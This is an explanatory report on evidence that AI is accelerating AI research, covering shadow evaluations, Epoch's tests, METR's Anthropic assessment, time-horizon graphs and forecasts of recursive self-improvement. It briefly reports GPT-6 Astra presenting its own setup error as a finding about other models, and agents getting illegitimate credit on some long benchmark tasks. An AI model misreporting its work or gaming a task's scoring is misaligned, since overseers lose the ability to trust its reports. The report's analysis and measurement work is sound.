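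Kirgis and colleagues, who include researchers from Princeton University and the UK AI Security Institute, designed what they call shadow evaluations to avoid both problems. They gave an AI agent the central question of a NeurIPS submission that was not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answer. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, processors for experiments and web access. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

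One question was whether researchers can split a language model's personality into separate traits and adjust them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to raise an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as clinical records, has become less accurate because the new data differ from the old. The agent for both was Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source harness called OpenClaw.

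The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 and the alarm paper 1.

The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. Their first ideas resembled the human authors' ideas, but they dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The alarm agent discarded six approaches in its first fourteen hours and concluded that no alarm relying on the model's inner workings could beat simpler methods. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

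Both agents could ask an AI reviewer for comments, and across about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections the experts later made, but mixed them with minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Neither agent started over, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments, and saw them drop attractive claims that their data did not support. The runs were not fully autonomous, because the researchers fixed a fault in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft.

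Before the runs, twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation or policy gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance of at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, which rarely happened. Sceptics now quote this study, but it also includes evidence that well-informed people underestimated the agents' engineering ability.

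### How much two rejections can show

The count of two failures alone is very little evidence of how often an agent can produce an acceptable paper. An agent that succeeded half the time would still fail twice in a row one time in four, and at the usual 95% level, two failures rule out only success rates above about 78%. NeurIPS also rejects most of the papers people submit.

The logs are better evidence than the count, because the two runs went wrong in similar ways. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and saw most of the same faults. That agent did find data with real-world changes in it, but it used its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, leaving little for testing the one it chose.

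The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the study's organisers disclose that they have publicly argued that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon. They released the reviews and the logs of one run so that others could judge (the other paper was still unpublished). The AI reviewer, which had no stake in the outcome, also rejected the papers, though more mildly. It was not tested on a good paper, so nobody knows whether it would have recognised one.

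A bigger limitation is that the test used Opus 4.8, which was not Anthropic's strongest model. Kirgis and colleagues could not run it on Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research. They did give Fable 5 a smaller job, asking it to improve the harness after some pilot runs. It made sweeping changes based on a single example and fixed none of the basic problems. Fable 5 thus failed a small, unplanned test of AI improving AI, though Anthropic had limited its abilities in this area.

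The August study is good evidence about two mid-2026 models on two questions, but by December both companies had released several newer models. Anyone who cited the study in December as proof that AI cannot do open-ended research was understating the uncertainty.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (October 2026) reports a later experiment on the third rung, where AI decides what to study. The agents produced five papers, and two AI models reviewed each paper twice. The reviewers rated correctness fairly high, at 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5, and novelty lower, at 3.0 and 2.2. One reviewer placed all five papers at workshop level, and the other was harsher. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the reviewer judged the main answer partly predictable from the way the agent had set up the study. No human expert graded the papers, so the scores deserve less weight than those from the shadow evaluations.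 The results are still much the same, with agents doing competent work on questions that don't promise much.

### A test on ordinary research work

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gave models tasks that its own staff do, such as planning a research project, running a pilot experiment, designing a graphic and drafting a short article. Its October round covered six models and eleven tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

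Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of the outputs, so the figure does not mean that AI can do 65% of the job. The models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the tested models could produce, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, when its own setup error had caused them.

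*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tested six models again in November, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and that none met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings.

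The result "none on any task" is narrower than it sounds. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models master, models will keep failing every task in the test even as they take over more of the work. Much of Epoch's work also differs from building AI models, so the result is better evidence about research judgment in general than about self-improvement.

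### Why similar systems can prove theorems

Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, the model that misread its own experiment, also set a record on Epoch's index of mathematical ability. In the same month as Epoch's first results, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). Long, original work with almost no human help was therefore possible by the autumn of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) also reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. These results are evidence against concluding from the shadow evaluations that AI has no new ideas.

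The difference is largely in how results are checked. A mathematician can write a proof in a language such as Lean, whose software verifies every step. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model proved a result about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics, and that physicists appointed by the company affirmed the Lean version while the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it does, but they do not have to follow every line of the argument.

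A low success rate matters less when the successes can be reliably identified. OpenAI's model made progress on only about 9% of the problems it received, which hardly matters if somebody can tell which 9%. Suppose an agent makes 500 attempts at a proof and succeeds in about 1% of them. A proof checker will identify the five or so that worked. Now suppose the 500 outputs are research papers, five of them good, and a reviewer judges each correctly 90% of the time. The reviewer will approve four or five of the good papers and about fifty of the bad ones, so only about one in twelve approved papers will be good.

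The choice of problem also matters, since mathematicians had often posed these problems long before and agreed that they were worth solving. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because people set the question in the shadow evaluations too. There, the agents had to decide which data would be a fair test, when an idea had really failed, and what a negative result meant. The alarm agent tried a handful of methods and concluded that none could work, whereas a proof that checked six cases and claimed to cover all of them would not have compiled in Lean.

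This contrast may not last. Kirgis and colleagues note that if an AI reviewer could reliably recognise good research, it could provide the score that open-ended research lacks, and developers could train agents against that score. After trying the new model himself, Mollick (2026) found in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that it was "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and that its remaining gaps had become harder to describe. This is one experienced user's impression, but the model is three months newer than the shadow evaluations.

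### Does better AI require this kind of research?

Anthropic's answer is mostly no. It argues that breakthrough ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, AI could do most of the work of building its successor even if NeurIPS would reject its papers.

This view rests partly on Claude's success rate on "open-ended" coding sessions, which reached 76% in May 2026, as judged by another Claude. But "open-ended" covers different kinds of tasks. In Anthropic's example, Claude had to find out why training jobs were crashing, and it was clear that it had succeeded when the crashes stopped. The agents in the shadow evaluations never got a signal like that.

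Kirgis and colleagues concede that faster AI progress may not depend on the skills they tested. They say they do not know how much of frontier development is open-ended research and how much is improving a well-defined metric, a question that people working inside the laboratories are best placed to answer.

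## How much is AI speeding up AI research?

A company can hand most of its coding to AI and still improve its models at the old pace, if coding wasn't what limited that pace. The figures commentators most often quote as signs that AI is speeding up research come from Anthropic. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In the second quarter of the year, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In October, staff who answered informal polls estimated, on average, that AI made them twelve times as fast. All three figures may be accurate, but none of them measures how fast the research is progressing.

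### Code counts and staff polls

AI can write the same share of code whether or not total output has grown. Suppose an engineer used to write 1,000 lines a week. If Claude now writes 800 of those lines, its share is 80% and output hasn't changed. If the engineer still writes 1,000 lines and Claude adds 4,000, its share is also 80%, but output has grown fivefold. How much the extra code helps research depends on what it does. It might implement a better training method or produce charts that nobody uses.

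In October 2025, an exchange on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, considered what it would mean if AI wrote 90% of a company's code. The estimate under discussion was that engineers would be less than twice as productive, not ten times as productive as they would seem if they wrote only one line in ten, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. Another participant objected that this would require a large drop in the quality of merged code, which seems unlikely at a company that reviews what it merges. But code can work and pass review without being much needed. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, gives examples from his own workplace, such as a tool that maps how a project's tasks depend on one another, and a complete redo of a project's statistics for a single sanity check.

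The eightfold figure does measure output, but only in lines of code. Anthropic called it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". AI also tends to use more lines for the same job. In METR's early 2025 trial with open-source developers, the ten with comparable data wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Because the sample was so small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6.

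AI that writes useful code speeds up only part of a researcher's job. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 40 of them spent coding. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, it takes 4 hours and the whole project takes 64, a speedup of 1.56 times. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still take 60 hours, a speedup of 1.67 times.

That calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, when easier coding also lets them do research they would otherwise never have started. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher told METR that staff now try many more ideas, including experiments they would once have skipped because setting one up could take a day or two.

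Kwa calculated how much more research eight times the code would produce if researchers adapt in this way. He used a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas, which treats research output as the amount of code raised to the power β, multiplied by everything else raised to the power 1 − β. β is the share of time that coding took before AI. If coding took half the time and everything else stays the same, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the research. If coding took 40% of the time, it gives about 2.3 times.

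Kwa also found that the result hardly depends on whether extra code can stand in for other kinds of work. If extra code is of little use on its own, researchers will spend less time coding, so AI must have made coding much faster to produce eight times the output (about 23 times faster, in one of Kwa's cases). That leaves researchers much more time for other work. If extra code is very useful, researchers will code most of the day, and a coding speedup of about five is enough to explain the same output. These effects nearly cancel, so the result stays between about 2.75 and 2.9.

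These estimates treat a line written by AI as equal to a line written by a person. The 1.8 correction for wordiness lowers Kwa's estimates to around 2. His own central estimate is 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling.

Faster researchers still have to wait for computers, so Kwa used a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the speedup of research equals the speedup of labour to the power 0.55, times the growth in computing power to the power 0.45. With computing power held fixed, researchers who get 2.8 times as much done speed up research by a factor of 1.8. The eightfold rise in code therefore corresponds to less than a doubling of research speed, before any discount for wordy or unneeded code. The calculation also leaves out AI's help with planning, reading and writing, which would raise the estimate.

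The staff polls cover the whole job, but they ask people to judge their own speed. Participants in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Inexperience with the tools explains part of that error, and Anthropic's staff are well practised, so the trial doesn't prove their answers wrong, but it does suggest that such answers need an outside check. In an Anthropic survey in March 2026, the median reported speedup was fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic could do equally well without AI if every technical employee could work four hours for each hour that passed. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) judged that the staff survey cited in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence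 about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

The twelvefold figure from October has an even weaker basis. It comes from Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

OpenAI's best-known figure measures spending. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites the company's report that among its researchers, the heaviest 10% of AI users went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day in early summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. People presumably wouldn't spend that much on something useless, but a sevenfold increase in spending is compatible with almost any gain in research progress.

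### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most direct attempt to measure the pace itself. According to the detailed summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

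Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores for its models climbed 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of public models alone could be read as a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with progress otherwise continuing at the same pace as before. Adding the newer unreleased models makes a lasting change look more plausible. METR also dated each model from the day most employees could use it, since a model may help with research for months before the public hears of it.

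METR gave its estimate of 1.9 a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions about how difficult the benchmarks are. When METR varied its assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1, barely any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

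The benchmark analysis alone therefore supports "faster" much better than "twice as fast". METR's headline conclusion is a judgement that also draws on interviews and internal data. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that rate. Because this estimate covers only well-specified tasks, it leaves open whether the models are improving as quickly at the kind of work on which agents failed in the shadow evaluations, where nobody could give them a score to beat.

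METR then estimated how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the extra speed, "perhaps" 80%. The estimate is a guess by people who had seen the internal evidence. Anthropic's staff had no consensus, and one named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

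If the contributions multiply, eighty percent of a doubling is a speedup of about 1.7 times (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). The same share of METR's lower and upper values would give 1.2 and 2.4 times, so AI may have sped up progress at Anthropic by a fifth or more than doubled it.

Two unrelated 80% figures are now in circulation, one for Claude's share of merged code and one for AI's share of the acceleration. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) gives both in one paragraph and describes the second as the part due to "AI assistance in code development", but that figure is METR's estimate of AI's contribution in general.

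Readers cannot check how METR got from the benchmark scores to its conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it withheld this information because it could speed up other developers. METR published a list of what it had seen but could not describe, and wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Even the people who saw everything disagreed about some of it, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

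How far to trust that judgement depends partly on METR's independence. Salvaggio calls the report "commissioned by Anthropic" and notes that the company was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Anthropic did invite METR in, but METR took no payment and kept control of its methods and conclusions. It received free model use, and it acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague checked that person's work. Partway through, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check on how the company divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. None of this suggests that METR invented its result. Its published numbers are untidy, and a team trying to please Anthropic before a share sale would have been unlikely to draw attention to 1.1.

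A change in training technique, rather than AI doing research, could also explain the acceleration. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026 that OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Epoch index had also begun to climb about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. OpenAI had just introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's scores show no such break in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, so Anthropic may have been getting the same benefit from the same technique a year later.

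This fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. The disagreement is about why the pace was still high in October 2026, and METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted. On the public evidence, nostalgebraist's explanation could still be right. The two explanations predict different trends, since a new training technique should steepen the line once, whereas AI that keeps getting better at research should steepen it again.

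Press reports handled the finding fairly well. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, and explained further down that this applied to well-specified tasks. Popular explainers were less careful. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, wrote that METR had "discovered" a doubling and believed "almost all" of it was due to AI, and called the emoji polls "surveys". Linch got the direction right but overstated the finding, turning a hedged guess of 80% into near-certainty about almost all of the doubling. The piece appeared two weeks after METR had published its caveats.

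### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

The day after METR's report, Ajeya Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the finding was a much bigger deal than it sounded. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. Kwa had estimated the effect on progress from what researchers produce. Cotra worked backwards from progress to estimate how much faster the researchers must have become.

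Cotra first separates two sources of progress. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods, which get more out of the same computing power. If each source used to contribute one unit of progress a year, the total was two. If the total doubles to four and computing power still contributes one, better methods must now contribute three, triple their earlier contribution. If methods had originally supplied two-thirds of the progress, their contribution would have to grow by a factor of 2.5. Cotra's range for this step is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because METR's estimate and AI's share in it are uncertain.

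In her second step, Cotra estimates how much more labour researchers would need to find methods two or three times as fast. Research also requires computing power for experiments, and she assumes that labour and computing power matter about equally. In a Cobb-Douglas formula, this means that output grows with the square root of labour. With the same computing power, doubling the output then takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, which gives her range of four to nine.

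The third step allows for easy discoveries coming first. If AI made researchers six times faster and then stopped improving, they would use up the easy ideas six times as fast, and progress would gradually slow towards its old rate. The speedup of labour therefore has to keep growing to sustain the doubled pace for months. For this reason, Cotra puts the current figure at "maybe" ten, and says that substantially more or less is plausible.

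She means that each researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside, and does everything faster, including thinking and reading. This is more demanding than having ten times as many researchers, because a team of ten has to coordinate and rarely does ten times as much as one person.

Each step is reasonable, but the result depends heavily on the number at the start. With progress split evenly between computing power and methods, and before the adjustment for easy ideas, the first two steps give the following:

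| Overall speedup | Speedup in finding methods | Speedup of researchers' labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

METR said that values of 1.3 and 3 would not surprise it. The 1.4 comes from the analysis with other developers' models, and 1.7 is the part of a doubling that METR's guess attributes to AI. Squaring widens the uncertainty from less than threefold for progress to twenty-five-fold for labour.

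Cotra notes that her estimate of ten "lines up surprisingly well" with the twelvefold speedup in the staff polls. The match deserves little weight, because her calculation could have come out at 3 or 25 and so would have looked consistent with many poll results. The polls are also unreliable for the reasons METR gave.

Cotra's assumption about computing power could make her estimate of the speedup too low or too high. If experiments are a tighter constraint than she supposes, labour must have sped up even more to produce the same progress. If better methods also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, as often happens, researchers can run more experiments on the same machines, and a smaller speedup would explain the progress. Cotra also assumes that the extra methods came from AI-assisted labour. On nostalgebraist's account, one unusually productive technique supplied much of the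 gain, so the researchers need not have become much faster.

Even so, the argument corrects the common misreading that "twice as fast" means an engineer finishes the day's work by lunchtime. Doubling overall progress from AI alone would require a much larger speedup in engineers' work, because AI labour by itself doesn't add chips or run larger training jobs. For the same reason, a twelvefold speedup for individual researchers doesn't imply twelvefold progress on the company's models, where the speedup could be much smaller.

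### Does the speedup feed itself?

If AI research stays at twice its old pace, three years will bring what would have taken six years at the old pace. If the pace doubles again each year, from two to four to eight times the old pace, three years will bring fourteen years' worth of progress. Linch projects the second pattern but doesn't give dates for the later doublings. METR's finding of a roughly twofold speedup is consistent with both patterns.

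Cotra expects some compounding, because better AI makes researchers faster and faster researchers produce better AI sooner. By what she calls a naive extrapolation, superintelligence could follow within a year. Her evidence is METR's report plus the reasoning above. In his article discussing the internal models, Mowshowitz wrote that full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation, with no clear bottleneck. He drew on both METR and what the companies had been saying for months, and wondered why so many people were surprised.

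Nine days later he was somewhat more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he put the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and worried that some people now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He wrote that small changes in how fast things accelerate can dramatically change when they happen.

Some short forecasts don't depend on compounding. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) tried several methods of predicting when a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human team in the world. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave a date by the end of 2027, and extending the staff's reports of their own speedup gave mid-2028. When they took their existing model of AI progress and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, the median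 moved to February 2027. The dates roughly agree, but the methods share much of their evidence, so several of them will be wrong together if METR's estimate is too high or if benchmark scores are a poor guide to research ability.

As with the successive machines in Good's argument, the loop sustains itself only if the gains don't shrink from one round to the next. If an improvement of 10 points speeds up research only enough to yield 1 or 2 more, and each later gain is likewise a tenth or a fifth of the one before, the loop still adds something, but the total levels off at about 11 to 12.5 points.

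In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published on 27 September, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) accepted that AI was already helping to improve itself, but estimated that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He relied on a mathematical model of the loop, data published by OpenAI, and evidence that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources as ideas get harder to find. He also argued that there were no signs of acceleration. He asked for better data and wrote that he could well be wrong.

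METR's report, published nearly six weeks after Naam wrote, counts against his claim about acceleration, at least for one company. The claim was defensible at the time if one looked only at released models, though Anthropic had already said publicly in August that AI was making its research significantly faster. The report is weaker evidence against the rest of his case. A speedup from AI shows that the loop exists and is stronger than he may have assumed, but METR did not measure whether it can sustain itself. The third step of Cotra's argument is close to one of Naam's points, that the companies may need better and better AI just to maintain their current pace. Cotra concludes from this that the present speedup must be huge, while Naam treats it as a constraint on progress.

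Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had made a less numerical case in March in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He argued that runaway self-improvement requires that models can keep improving themselves, that each round yields a bigger gain than the last, and that the process doesn't lose efficiency as it runs. He expected friction to prevent all three. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but a better score doesn't always make a model more useful to people. The best researchers make many ideas work together. He estimated that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after its initial training, lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. As a company adds more agents and computing power to a problem, more of the work is lost or repeated.

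Lambert's evidence is mostly knowledge of how laboratories build models, along with an older argument by Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. None of it directly measures the speed of a feedback loop. It also predates METR's report by more than seven months, and his more recent "moderate's view" from September, *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026), came before the report too. But he had predicted a year or more of rapid progress, and a trend that would look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. If the pace of progress doubled once and then held steady, that would not contradict his prediction. His point about single numbers also fits METR's result, which covers little besides well-specified tasks.

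Patel gives the best reply to that point. Mathematicians want understanding, so a machine that only proves theorems misses much of what they value, whereas AI companies mainly want a recipe that works and can test one by running it. In his view, much of AI research consists of persistently combining known ideas, which current systems do well. He cites METR's report as evidence that this is already happening, but his confidence also comes from AI's recent successes in mathematics. If he is right, the weakness in open-ended research that experts found in the shadow evaluations may slow AI development less than Lambert expects. The argument works best for experiments that finish quickly. A company can learn within hours whether a change helps a small model, but it may need months to learn whether it helps a large one.

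*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates the feedback loop into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, labour adds to the total research effort, and that effort produces more capable AI. Davidson changed his mind a good deal about the first stage in light of METR's evidence, because a moderate rise in capability had apparently brought a large rise in useful labour. He changed his mind only a little about the second. If labour roughly doubled the pace with no matching increase in computing power, the strictest view, that a shortage of experiments would block any real speedup, must be wrong. But the shortage could still take effect later, which Davidson had always thought more plausible. He also found some evidence on the third stage that research effort produces more progress than he had believed, since part of the recent speedup came from progress being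 easier, as with reinforcement learning. Overall, he updated strongly towards early automation of AI research and moderately towards an intelligence explosion.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, identifies two physical constraints that remain even if AI does all the thinking: the fixed amount of computing power available for experiments and the months it can take to train each new generation of models. Forethought thinks there are plausible ways around both, because better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power that experiments and training runs need. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The forecasts with the shortest timelines depend on this finding more than any other,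 and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

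## What does the graph of AI "time horizons" show, and how is it misread?

Many forecasts of automated AI research start from a graph that METR first published in March 2025. It plots each leading model's time horizon against its release date. The time horizon is the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take humans. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had one of 110 minutes. By February 2026 the newest results had "turned the dial from feverish to panicked", according to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026). Time horizons had doubled roughly every seven months, but the story described this as AI "getting twice as good".

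### How METR makes the graph

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster. Software can score every task automatically.

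Professionals with about five years' experience made timed attempts at most of the tasks. METR defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow ones. If one person took one hour and another took four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For 21 tasks without usable attempts, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

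Each model then attempted each task about eight times in a harness. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR described this decline by fitting a logistic curve to each model's results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance.

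Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Suppose its 80% horizon is 70 minutes. Then *β* is about 0.6, and the curve predicts success on 81% of one-hour tasks, 70% of three-hour tasks, 40% of 24-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. The model fails fairly often at tasks much shorter than 12 hours and sometimes succeeds at much longer ones, with no sharp change at 12 hours.

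The 50% and 80% horizons aren't independent measurements, because both come from the same curve, which has only two adjustable numbers. If a model gets better at very long tasks, its 80% horizon can get shorter because the whole curve becomes flatter.

To find the trend, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons. In the original paper, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate. In January 2026, METR published Time Horizon 1.1, a version with more long tasks, in which the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days (METR, 2026). A later correction brought this to about 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the latest doubling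 time, from November 2026, is about 3.6 months.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 as corrected, since 2023 | 129 days | 7 times |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

### When models outgrew the tasks

A test can find the task length at which a model fails half the time only if it includes enough tasks that the model fails. By early 2026 METR was running out of such tasks. Its set had 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The estimate of the model's time horizon therefore depended on a handful of tasks, and METR had often guessed how long these would take a person.

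METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with an interval from six hours to nearly 98, as Aigazine reported. In March METR (2026) disclosed a mistake in its regularization, a statistical technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. Fixing the mistake cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Commentators who quoted 14.5 hours in February reported the published estimate accurately, but the interval was already too wide for them to rely on the exact number.

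In May METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. At the same time, it warned on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes the graph, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. Agents had also gotten credit for long tasks without doing them properly. According to Metavert, reviewers judged that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks of over eight hours were illegitimate.

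METR used other tests for newer models. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 five difficult tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", mainly because of its result in that contest and information from Anthropic. This comparison doesn't give the difference in hours.

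METR published a new version of the graph on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new graph uses much longer tasks, and according to Faisal it shows that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. That figure depends largely on researchers' estimates of how long people would need, because nobody had timed people on most of the new tasks.

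The update also includes tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, where every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. There are too few tasks of this kind to draw a reliable trend line for judgment yet.

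Better data may not solve every problem with long tasks. Cotra points out that an hour of debugging is hard to divide among several people, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long software project is easier to divide, and may be a collection of shorter tasks. If so, an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might keep a project of any size moving, with other agents assigning the work and keeping records. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a large project well is itself a long task. Since it might work in part, nobody knows exactly what a horizon of several months would mean in practice.

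### Common misreadings

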